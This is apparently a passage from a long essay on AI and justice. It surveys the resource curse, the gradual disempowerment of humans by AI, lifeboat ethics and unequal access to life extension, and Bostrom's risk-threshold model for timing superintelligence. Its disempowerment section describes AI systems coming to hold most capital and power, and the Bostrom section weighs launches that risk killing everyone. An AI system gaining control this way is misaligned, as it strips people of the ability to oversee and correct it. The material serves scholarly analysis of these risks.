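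They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave many of their people poor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently such countries can turn out. Both were very poor at the start of the 1970s. Each had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

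Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats in oil states share the oil money when they face a serious threat of revolt. This finding supports the claim about incentives, but it also means that people who lose their value as workers do not automatically become destitute. Drago and Laine reply that AI would also remove the threat of revolt, because a government with automated surveillance and armed drones could find and crush a rebellion without relying on soldiers who might change sides.

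Norway is the main counterexample. It put its oil revenue into a fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen, and it remained a democracy with excellent public services. Drago and Laine stress that Norway was already a stable and well-run democracy when it found oil. Its example is therefore less relevant to autocracies, but the countries that host the leading Western AI companies are also democracies. One study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. However, a fully automated state would not need people to staff its offices and army, as Norway's government always has.

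Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this broader case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), fearing that people could lose control step by step, without a sudden seizure of power by AI, as competition pushes companies and governments to automate. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, one of the paper's authors listed what keeps a state answerable to its people besides their taxes: humans do its thinking and make up its police and army, and citizens can revolt or vote leaders out. The commenter expects all of these ties to weaken at about the same time as the labour share falls, and also thinks that AI systems would end up owning nearly all capital, since they would understand a fast-changing economy better than any human investor. Today's rich would then be left behind too.

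*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states might stop caring about ordinary citizens but argues that there is little reason to expect the leaders of powerful states and AI companies to lose control too, provided their AI systems do what they want. If this is right, a few people would keep power and everyone else would lose it, which is closer to the lifeboat argument than to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe.

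The gradual scenario also assumes that AI development will continue without interruption while people lose their jobs and influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption as common to such scenarios. The assumption is open to question because angry voters might halt automation while they still have the power to do so. According to Imas, a rise in unemployment of even two percentage points can transform a country's politics.

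### What votes and great wealth could do

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one respect. Governments now avoid very high taxes partly because they want people to work hard and start businesses, and that reason would disappear if machines did both. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the rich much more heavily once economic growth no longer depended on them.

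Rich democracies already support millions of people who will never work again. They typically spend around 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. This shows that a government can provide for people who bring in no revenue, but not that elections would survive if almost nobody's labour mattered. Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens might keep some leverage through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. This is a poor foundation for democracy. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that they threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that rulers might treat a population able to make viruses as a danger to control.

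Collecting a tax on capital would be harder than voting for it. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, he can put all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5 per cent a year, he would need about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country, but at 100 per cent he would need only a year. They therefore want countries to agree on a global tax. Albrecht objects that even a global tax would discourage saving, so workers would have fewer machines to work with and earn lower wages. His objection is strong while most people still live on wages. After the collapse in the example, however, losing a fifth of all wages would cost workers 10 units, and a tax of slightly more than 1 per cent on capital income would make up the loss.

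By the same arithmetic, providing for everyone could be cheap. Before automation, all workers together earned 60 units, and paying out that much again would have taken more than all capital income. After automation, it would take 6.3 per cent of capital income. A government could make the family in the example better off than before without being very generous, though land in popular places would stay scarce and its price might rise sharply. How governments could collect and share the money, for instance through public wealth funds, is a separate question.

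Votes offer little protection across borders. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a machine in Texas cannot vote for taxes on the company that owns it, and her own government may have no AI companies to tax. The main rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. If they kept giving the same fraction while their economies grew tenfold, aid would also grow tenfold. But the garment worker would depend on the goodwill of foreign voters who no longer needed anything she made.

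## Is it wrong to develop life extension or enhancement that only some will get?

Suppose that foreign voters do let the garment worker down. AI helps scientists find a treatment that adds a century of healthy life, but it costs a million dollars and she cannot get it. Suppose too that building the AI endangered nobody, so her only complaint is that others receive something she doesn't. Whether it was wrong to develop the treatment then depends largely on whether other people's long lives leave her worse off. If they don't, the case for stopping the treatment is weak, though she may still have a strong claim to help in getting it.

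### Two lifeboats

In *Lifeboat Ethics*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1974) compared each rich country to a lifeboat carrying fifty people, with room for ten more, while a hundred others swim around it. If the fifty took everyone aboard, the boat would sink and everyone would drown. If they took ten, they would have to choose which ten, and would lose their safety margin. Hardin thought they should admit nobody. He argued that a passenger who felt guilty could give up his seat, but that the person who took it would not feel that guilt.

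Hardin thought population growth made the choice harsher. He imagined the United States, which had 210 million people in 1973, sharing everything equally with a group of poorer countries that had the same total population. Each American would share with one foreigner at first, but with more than eight after 87 years at the growth rates of the time. He therefore opposed open immigration and a proposed world food bank.

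The philosopher Onora O'Neill, then publishing as Onora Nell, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lifeboat Earth* (Nell, 1975). She argued that because people have a right not to be killed without justification, others have a duty to try to prevent famine deaths, and bear some of the blame if they do nothing. She imagined six survivors in a boat with enough food and water to keep everyone alive until rescue. If the others withhold food from one man and he starves, in her view they have killed him, and can't plead that it was him or them or that they merely let him die. She thought the real world resembled a boat whose provisions are stored in the first-class quarters, so that a few passengers control whether the rest survive.

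Hardin's argument depends on a fixed capacity, but the supply of a pill can grow, and making more may even lower the price for everyone. When the obstacle is a patent or an export ban, O'Neill's well-stocked boat is the better comparison. A cell therapy that needs specialised hospitals falls somewhere between the two, since places would be scarce for years but governments could add more by building clinics and training nurses. The boat's fixed size is an idealised assumption, and *Lifeboat governance on spaceship earth* uses Hardin to illustrate O'Neill's criticism that much political theory relies on such assumptions and so gives real governments poor guidance.

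Life extension raises Hardin's worry about population again, because people who live for centuries need food and homes throughout. Answering a reader's question about this, Pogge (2006) imagined a world population held steady at 10 billion. If people lived 500 years on average instead of 80, births would have to fall from about 125 million a year to perhaps 20 million. Pogge saw nothing wrong with humanity choosing this if everyone could have the treatment, but expected serious moral problems in the more likely case that only some could.

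The philosopher John Harris (2002) is less worried about crowding. In *Intimations of Immortality*, he expects the effect on world population to be negligible for hundreds of years, because cost and risk would keep the number of users tiny. This argument depends on the exclusion that critics object to, so nobody can consistently make it while promising that the treatment will soon reach everyone.

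O'Neill's charge of killing also has a limit. The food in her boat already exists, and the man would have lived if the others had not kept it from him. A woman who can't afford the treatment for ageing would have died at about the same age if nobody had invented it, so the inventors have not killed her. A government that stopped a factory from making copies she could afford would come much closer to killing her. O'Neill's reasoning therefore counts against blocking cheap copies, but not against the research.

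### "Doubtful ethics"

Harris expects that even in rich countries only a minority will get life extension, so mortals and "immortals" will live side by side. He uses "immortals" loosely, for people whose lives have been greatly extended by medicine. They would still die from accidents and infections, and he cites a calculation by the biologist Steven Austad that they might live to 1,200 on average if their death rate matched that of 11-year-olds now. Harris considers it undesirable to have two such populations and thinks justice is the main ethical problem with the treatments. But he calls it "doubtful ethics" to deny goods to some people because we can't provide them for all.

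Harris gives the example of twins who both have cancer, one curable and the other not. No doctor would leave the curable twin to die out of fairness to the other. Hospitals also don't withhold kidney transplants until they have enough kidneys for everyone who needs one. He calls the principle "no dogs in mangers", after the fable of the dog that could not eat hay but kept the cattle away from it.

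The case of the twins differs from the lifeboat argument because medicine can't help the incurable twin, whereas the argument is about people whom medicine could help if someone paid. Suppose both twins are curable and the hospital treats only the one with a rich godmother. It would still be wrong to let her die too, but her brother would now have a complaint against the hospital. Harris accepts this half of the argument. He says that justice requires "strenuous and realistic efforts" to share the benefits, and suggests that Europeans should perhaps think themselves wicked for performing many transplants while poor countries perform few or none.

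In *Collective suttee* (2004), John Davis, also a philosopher, compares a ban on life extension to suttee, the practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. The ban would stop some people from living longer because others can't. He argues that people who could have afforded the treatment would lose decades or centuries of life, while the have-nots would gain little or nothing, since the ban would not lengthen their lives. In other contexts, we think it wrong to take a great deal from some people when this hardly helps anyone else. Davis concludes that a ban is probably unjustified.

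Davis takes seriously one subtle way in which other people's long lives could harm those who miss out. In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*, he describes a man who dies at 80 in a city where his richer neighbours live to 190. The man could have hoped to reach about 90 without the treatment, so he has lost ten years by that standard, or 110 compared with his neighbours. Davis suggests multiplying the years the treatment would have added by the man's chance of getting it. If he had a 20 per cent chance of an extra 100 years, that adds 20 years to the original ten, so he has lost 30. A ban would bring the figure back down to ten only by taking away that chance, so it is hard to see how he would benefit.

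Davis also compares life extension to organ transplants, since nobody thinks a shortage of organs is a reason to ban them. But most countries forbid the sale of kidneys, and their hospitals allocate them by factors such as medical need, tissue match and time on the waiting list. The comparison therefore also supports using a lottery or a queue to allocate the first places in a life-extension clinic, which is more than Davis wants. According to Nicholas Agar's review of his 2018 book *New Methuselahs*, Davis thinks the rich should have immediate access to whatever proven treatment they can buy.

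Davis could point out that selling a kidney to a rich patient deprives someone else of it, while selling her a pill doesn't, because the factory can make another. That is a good defence of selling pills, but it doesn't apply to a clinic that can treat only a hundred people a year, where a rich buyer would take someone else's place.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means making people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Derek Parfit turned it into a general objection in the 1990s. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, a world in which only some people are blind would become better in one respect if everyone else went blind too, even though no blind person would benefit. Many people find this absurd. The objection applies only to those who think inequality is bad in itself. It doesn't apply to prioritarians, who care about how badly off people are rather than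 the gap between them and others, or to people who oppose inequality only for its effects.

Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect, because it would be more equal. But he would not blind anyone to bring it about, because equality is not all that matters. He also rejects the assumption that makes the objection seem decisive, which is that nothing can be better or worse in any way unless it is better or worse for somebody. Many people would think it bad if sinners fared better than saints in the afterlife, even if making the sinners worse off helped none of the saints.

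On either side of this dispute, a critic who wants to justify a ban on life extension has to do more than point to unequal access. The critic has to show that the ban would make some people better off, or at least prevent a harm to them. Temkin could say that equality counts in favour of a ban and still reject it, because people would lose so many years of life. Davis, citing the philosopher Richard Arneson, goes further and calls levelling down unjust.

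### What research should aim at

In *Who wants to live forever?* (2007), Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget ask whether research meant to lengthen life contributes to a more just world. This question about the purpose of research comes before the question of who may use its results. When they wrote, life expectancy was below 40 in some African countries and between 70 and 80 in rich ones. They could not see how to justify trying to extend the lives of people who already lived longer. The dog-in-the-manger argument doesn't answer this objection, because a scientist who studies malaria instead of ageing isn't keeping an existing treatment from anyone.

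They object to projects whose main goal is to take people beyond the average life expectancy, but not to research on the diseases of old age. They argue that people have a right to live to the average age, but that living longer is an enhancement, and the idea of a right doesn't suit enhancements well. But average life expectancy differs between countries. If they mean the average in a person's own country, a woman in a poor country would lose her right to further life decades before a woman in a rich one. If they mean the average in rich countries, the woman in the poor country has a strong claim to medicines that would help her reach it, perhaps including drugs that slow ageing.

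Harris doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of research. He thinks societies will have to decide whether to treat cancer, heart disease or dementia with something that also lengthens life, and will probably never face a separate decision about whether to make people immortal. It would be very hard to tell a patient of 50 that she must die because the only cure would let her live to 200. His argument seems right for most treatments companies are now pursuing, including Retro's. Pijnenburg and Leget could still object to a drug that only gave healthy people extra decades and did nothing for the sick.

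Harris also poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks people are owed a "fair innings" of perhaps 70 years and nothing after that. If a treatment saves lives, society should provide it to as many people as it can afford, choosing them fairly. If extra years are a luxury, like an expensive car, society has no duty to provide them, but then it is unclear why people shouldn't buy them with their own money. This dilemma leaves out luxuries that harm other people. For example, a city can reasonably ban private cars from a crowded street even if cars are useful.

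The philosopher Michal Masny (2022) argues in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice* that justice demands this research. He considers a technology that adds at least 20 healthy years, and starts from the premise that everyone should have sufficient opportunity for a complete life, with enough achievement, love, social contribution, recognition and pleasure. Poverty often forces people to choose among these. A warehouse worker who moves items between containers all day has little chance to achieve much at work, and may have no time or money for study while her children are young. With another 20 years of good health, including the ability to have children later, she could study and raise children one after the other. She would also have more time to recover from a bad marriage or a serious injury.

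Critics might answer that the real problem is her poverty, and that longer lives would only make it easier to ignore. Masny compares opposing life extension on these grounds to withholding imperfect cancer treatments so that people keep looking for a cure. He thinks it is unacceptable to let people suffer avoidable harm to remind everyone else of the problem.

Masny's argument supports the research only if the treatment reaches people like the warehouse worker, as he says himself. If only the rich received the 20 years, the opportunities he describes would go mostly to people who already had plenty, so a developer can't use his argument to defend a product that she will never be able to buy. Masny wants access to be unconditional, partly because a test of who had too few opportunities would be intrusive and would stigmatise those who passed it.

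### What the excluded could lose

The political philosopher Michael Blake gives a reason to think that unequal lifespans would hurt the people left out. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, Blake (2025) argues that a democracy needs citizens who listen to one another and sometimes accept less than they could get. People find this easier when they recognise their own lives in other people's. A banker and a cleaner may have little else in common, but both turn 30 and 50, know roughly what those birthdays mean, and expect to grow old. If the banker could expect to live to 160 and the cleaner to 80, turning 50 would mean something quite different to each, and choosing a career or a partner might too.

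Blake thinks the rich would then find it easier to see the poor as another kind of creature. He cites evidence that very wealthy people already tend to explain poverty by the moral failings of the poor, or by something close to a biological difference. These findings don't measure whether a longer life would add to their contempt. The richest American men can already expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest. Few people know their neighbours' life expectancy, but they would notice a 90-year-old woman who looked 30.

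Davis expects long lives to make society wiser and less violent. Agar advises caution about such forecasts, noting that predictions of the unstoppable spread of liberal democracy sounded much more plausible just after the fall of European communism than they do now. The same caution applies to Blake's forecast, which he offers only as a risk. He does not consider it a decisive reason to condemn life extension, and allows that there may be good enough reasons to accept unequal access.

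The levelling-down objection does not apply to Blake's argument, because if he is right, preventing the gap would protect the cleaner's standing as a citizen. But his argument concerns people who vote together and live under the same laws, and the lifeboat critics need one that covers more people. It gives Americans a reason to share a treatment with poorer Americans, but little reason to share it with a garment worker in Bangladesh.

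Longer lives could also let people hold wealth and power for longer. Davis mentions dictators who live far too long and rich people with more time to consolidate their advantages. An investment that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about sevenfold in 40 years and about 350-fold in 120. Death now often interrupts this growth, because heirs divide or spend the fortune and governments may tax it. A dictator's death also gives his subjects at least a chance of something better.

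Davis nevertheless thinks the burdens on the have-nots would be too small to justify a ban. This is less obvious when we add up the burdens than when we compare one person who would lose a century under a ban with another who would be spared a little resentment. Suppose a million rich people each gain 100 years, or 100 million years in total. If eight billion other people each lost the equivalent of about four and a half days of life, their total loss would be just as large.

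Many philosophers would object to this sum because they don't think sparing billions of people a few days each could justify taking a century from anyone. But bad government takes much more than a few days from some people. If an entrenched elite closed the clinics in a poor district, some children there could die. Davis's conclusion therefore depends on a political forecast as well as a moral principle, and it is more secure in a country where voters can still tax and remove the powerful.

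### Other uses of the money

Research that harms nobody can still be a poor use of money. *Justice and biogerontology* (2022), a set of slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, accepts that unequal benefits are not necessarily wrong, particularly if everyone gains something. But a government could instead spend the money on tackling the causes of existing gaps in life expectancy, which would both help people and reduce inequality.

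MacLean (2024) goes further and sees no justification for countries such as the United States or Britain to spend health-care money on extending the normal lifespan. He compares two societies with the same total amount of life, one with fewer people who live longer and the other with more people who live shorter lives, and sees no reason to think the first is better. Kuruc and Manley disagree and call research on slowing ageing a valuable and neglected investment. They assume that the same number of people would live, each for longer and in better health, so the total amount of life would grow. Much of the disagreement is about whether longer lives would mean fewer births. MacLean's comparison would be the right one if each person who lived to 160 took the place of someone who would otherwise have been born.

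Kuruc and Manley add that biological ageing causes most deaths even in the least developed regions, so slowing it would not help only the rich. This weakens the claim that ageing is a rich country's problem, but a count of deaths treats a child who dies of malaria the same as a man who dies of heart failure at 80, though the child loses far more years. Someone who wanted to reduce the gap in lifespans would still start by preventing deaths like the child's.

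Exclusion also makes research a worse bargain for the public. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on finding a drug that gives each patient ten more healthy years. If a million people take it, the research costs $1,000 for each year gained. If 100 million take it, the research costs $10 for each year gained. A government that pays for the research therefore has good reason to insist on wide access, even apart from fairness.

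Much of the money is private, however. Davis distinguishes a "total planner", who would arrange all of a society's goods, from the partial planners who exist and control only some of them. He thinks a total planner might have to meet other needs first, but that it is permissible for partial planners to pursue life extension even though others have not met those needs. Agar replies that this protects billionaires from fair criticism. He argues that a citizen can say her country spends too much on weapons and too little on education without having a plan for every school.

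Agar's main example is Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said that space travel was the only way he could see to spend his fortune. Bezos also funds research on life extension, which Agar compares to buying a fleet of Porsches. Agar thinks people should be as free to fund the research as they are to buy the cars, but that they could do something morally better with the money. This is a criticism of rich people's priorities, much like Goodman's, and does not support a ban.

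### When one person's gain is another's loss

Economists call goods positional when they are valuable mainly because other people have less of them. Height is the usual example. A tall man may have an advantage over shorter rivals, but if everyone grew by ten centimetres, nobody would gain an advantage and everyone would have the inconvenience of needing a bigger bed. A cure for arthritis is different because it relieves a patient's pain however many other people have had it.

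Cognitive enhancement can be both kinds of good. Suppose ten equally able people apply for one job, so each has a 10 per cent chance. Five of them take a drug that makes each of them twice as likely to be hired as each of the others. Their chances rise to about 13 per cent each, and the others' chances fall to just under 7 per cent each. If the other five take the drug too, everyone is back at 10 per cent but has paid for the drug. A ban in this case would not be levelling down, because it would restore the chances that the five without the drug had lost.

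But the job might be in surgery, and a surgeon with a better memory might make fewer mistakes, which would benefit patients who had taken nothing themselves. Bostrom (2003) makes roughly this distinction in *Human genetic enhancements*. He would promote enhancements that are good in themselves or benefit other people, and discourage those that bring only a positional advantage or may worsen inequality. But most enhancements of intelligence would have both kinds of effect, so a policy would have to depend on how people used them, for instance in a laboratory looking for new antibiotics or in a contest between two advertising agencies.

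Positional goods also put pressure on people who don't want them. A memory drug is hard to refuse when every other candidate for your job is taking it, whereas someone who refuses a longevity pill can still enjoy an ordinary human life. Davis calls people who could afford life extension but turn it down "Will-nots", and describes their refusal as a kind of suicide. Agar disagrees. After about 30, the risk of dying in any given year doubles every seven to ten years, and he argues that declining to reduce that risk is more like smoking than like switching off a life-support machine. He thinks a person who values an ordinary human life can rationally make that choice.

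A longer life is mostly not positional, because a grandmother's extra years with her family are just as good if her neighbour also lives longer. Jobs and houses are exceptions, and Harris notes that new generations might have to compete indefinitely with all the earlier ones for both. A professor who kept her post for 150 years would block it for several successors, even if everyone had the treatment. Sharing life extension widely would therefore solve the problem of exclusion but not this competition. For companies that compete with one another, the newest AI systems are more like the memory drug.

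### Subsidy, delay or prohibition

Transhumanists have their own reasons to oppose a lifeboat for only a few. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, says they believe enhancements should be widely available. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, treats wide access as a basic condition of the transhumanist project. He argues that, ideally, everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of present humans, and that it would not be good enough if only a tiny elite had it. His reasons include fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering, as well as the more selfish reason that wide access improves your own chances.

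This limits what would count as success, but it doesn't require a developer to wait until everyone can be included. Bostrom thinks it favours moving faster. A company that sold the treatment to a thousand billionaires and honestly expected the price to fall could therefore claim to share his ideal. If the price never fell, the project would have failed by his standard.

If a medicine helps its users without harming anyone else, the fact that some people can't get it is a reason to subsidise it. Davis thinks justice requires society to subsidise access as far as it can afford, and would tax people who have the treatment a bit more to help pay for those who don't. Agar suspects that widening access would take much more than a surcharge on billionaires who have had the treatment. He is probably right about the early years. If a million people bought a treatment for $1 million each and paid a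 10 per cent surcharge, the $100 billion raised would treat only 100,000 more people. If the price later fell to $100, the same sum would treat a billion. At first, then, governments might do more good by spending money on making the treatment cheaper than by buying it at full price for a few patients.

Delay is harder to justify, because some people would die while they waited. The World Economic Forum article warns that delay could also postpone the day when the treatment becomes cheap, as television sets eventually did. Waiting helps the excluded only if somebody uses the time to widen access. Suppose a regulator held back the treatment for three years until its owner had licensed cheap copies. If a million buyers aged about 70 each had a 4 per cent chance of dying every year, about 115,000 would die before it went on sale. But if the licences cut the wait in poorer countries from twenty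 years to fifteen, about 10 million more people would live to receive it, out of 100 million of the same age there.

A regulator could often get the licences without the delay by making them a condition of approval while the trials were still running. Gilead, for example, granted licences for lenacapavir before American regulators approved the drug for preventing HIV. It makes sense to set such conditions early, because the owner needs a government's permission before the treatment goes on sale. Twenty years later, the people who have taken it may be rich, powerful and reluctant to share it.

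Unequal access alone does not justify banning life extension or enhancement. There is a strong enough case for banning an enhancement that only helps its users beat other people, or one that would let a small group keep political power indefinitely. Even then, the ban would have to work. If one country banned a treatment and its neighbour sold it, rich people would travel to get it, and the ban would exclude only those who could not afford the journey.

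## The case for speed: Bostrom's model of the interests of people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today can expect longer lives if developers build superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of killing everyone. He compares delaying it to a regulator holding back a life-extending treatment while some of the people waiting for it die. This is the fullest reply to the lifeboat critics from those who favor speed, because on his account the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain.

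Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the title of their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. He rejects the comparison between building AGI and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, and compares it instead to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live without a bypass operation. The operation could kill her at once, but if it works she gains years of better health. She might do better to wait if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Unlike the patient, who risks only her own life, an AGI developer risks everyone's.

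### Safety for future people, speed for the living

Bostrom is better known for an argument that puts safety first. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

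Avoiding extinction still matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. If the stars remained usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction would lose just as much on average. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent catastrophe, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

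This argument takes the impersonal view, since almost all of those lives belong to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss though comparable to those from poverty and disease. But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some living people would survive that long below 1 per cent. Someone who cared only about the living would then want to keep them alive until the benefits arrived, and so would put more emphasis on speed.

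In 2003 Bostrom didn't calculate how much risk such a person should accept. The 2026 paper does this for superintelligence and leaves the impersonal view for later work. The two papers are therefore consistent, but their advice differs because they consider the interests of different people.

### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. If it is launched, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average.

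Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. A person then has a 1 − x chance of living the 1,400 years, so her expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400. This is more than 40 years if 1 − x is greater than 40/1,400, or about 2.9 per cent. Launching therefore raises her life expectancy as long as x is below about 97 per cent. This limit is her risk threshold.

The threshold doesn't depend much on the exact figure of 1,400. If success gave people 400 years, the threshold would be 90 per cent, and with 200 years it would be 80 per cent. But if ageing proved incurable and superintelligence added only 20 years, (1 − x) × 60 would have to be more than 40, and the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent. This is still higher than Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

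Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

In the formula, m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before AGI, which is 1/40 in his example, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before AGI and q₁ after it. Someone with a constant yearly risk of m lives for 1/m more years on average, so her remaining life is worth q₀/m₀ without AGI and q₁/m₁ if the launch succeeds. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which can be rearranged to give the formula. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent, rising to 67 per cent if it also made every year twice as good.

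Bostrom gives both kinds of life a positive value, so the formula leaves out outcomes worse than death. These could matter a great deal when lives are so long. A 1 per cent chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good would cancel out 14 expected years of ordinary life. Bostrom points out that the formula also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. People could then accept an even higher chance of building one, but only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. A footnote adds that x could instead be the expected fraction of people killed, which raises a separate problem of fairness.

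### Whether to wait a year

Few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Soares and Yudkowsky write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and they call the choice between now and never a false one. Bostrom agrees that the choice is about timing, and most of his paper compares different launch dates.

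A simplified example, which isn't Bostrom's, shows the trade-off in waiting. Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and another year of safety research would reduce this to 18 per cent. Suppose also that everyone alive after a successful launch gets the new medicine.

A healthy woman of 22 has a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If developers launch now, she has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If they wait a year, the chance of surviving the launch rises to 82 per cent, but she must first live through the year. Her overall chance is then 0.9993 × 0.82, or about 81.9 per cent, so she should want them to wait. A man in his early eighties has about a 6 per cent chance of dying in the next year. Waiting would cut his chance of surviving from 80 per cent to 0.94 × 0.82, or about 77.1 per cent, so he should want them to launch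 now.

The two choices are equally good for someone with a yearly risk of death of about 2.4 per cent, which is typical of people in their early seventies in rich countries. A healthy AI executive in his early forties who cares only about survival should therefore want to wait. The example leaves out the value of the extra year itself and the option of waiting longer, both of which Bostrom's model includes.

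### The best delay

Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by the same fraction every year. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is then:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 per cent a year gives an r of about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In this model, waiting is worthwhile for as long as people gain more from research that lowers the risk of catastrophe than they lose through ordinary deaths.

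The table shows some results from this formula. A fall of 10 per cent a year means the risk drops by a tenth of its current level, for instance from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
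| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk justifies a longer delay. The longest delays usually come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because researchers soon finish the most important work when progress is very fast, and people die waiting for little added safety when it is very slow. In the harshest result in the table, the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year. Under the formula, it is then best to launch at once, even with even odds of killing everyone, because half of 1,400 years is still far more than 40.

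Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. One change is to discount the future, which means giving benefits less weight the later they come. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay without discounting is about eight months. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year raises it to about 2.6 years, because most of the 1,400 years are so distant that they then count for little.

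If life after AGI would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls back to zero. But with the same discount rate and rate of progress, an immediate launch is never best under Bostrom's formula when the risk is above about 34 per cent, however much better life would become. People enjoy the better life only if the launch succeeds, so at higher risks it is still worth waiting to improve the odds.

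Risk aversion makes waiting more attractive again. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom represents this by raising the total value of a person's life to the power of 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value length of life. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet. In the example, this raises the best delay from zero to about a year.

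The same power of 0.74 would lower the threshold in the go/no-go model only from 97 to about 93 per cent. Even the square-root model used earlier to illustrate prioritarianism, in which each extra year loses value faster, would lower it only to 83 per cent. Ordinary caution therefore still leaves a case for launching, as long as success brings more than a thousand years of good life.

### Why a pause should come late

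A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers cannot yet study AGI itself. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects moderate progress before AGI. Once it exists, researchers could study it directly and use it in their work, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. Progress would then slow because the easier problems would already be solved.

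On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan would sometimes be to get there fast and then pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

Bostrom also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is. In his example, they begin with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. Their estimate should fall to about 24 per cent if the system passes and rise to about 64 per cent if it fails. They should therefore choose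 a rule for responding to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to pause later. A national ban might push the work into the military or into less careful countries. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead dangerously when it ended. The pause might also never end, partly because the decision might always rest with healthy people, who would have an interest in waiting a little longer each time.

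Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. This seriously weakens his advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, because a race to AGI could leave the leading company with too small a lead to pause. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

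### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want speed

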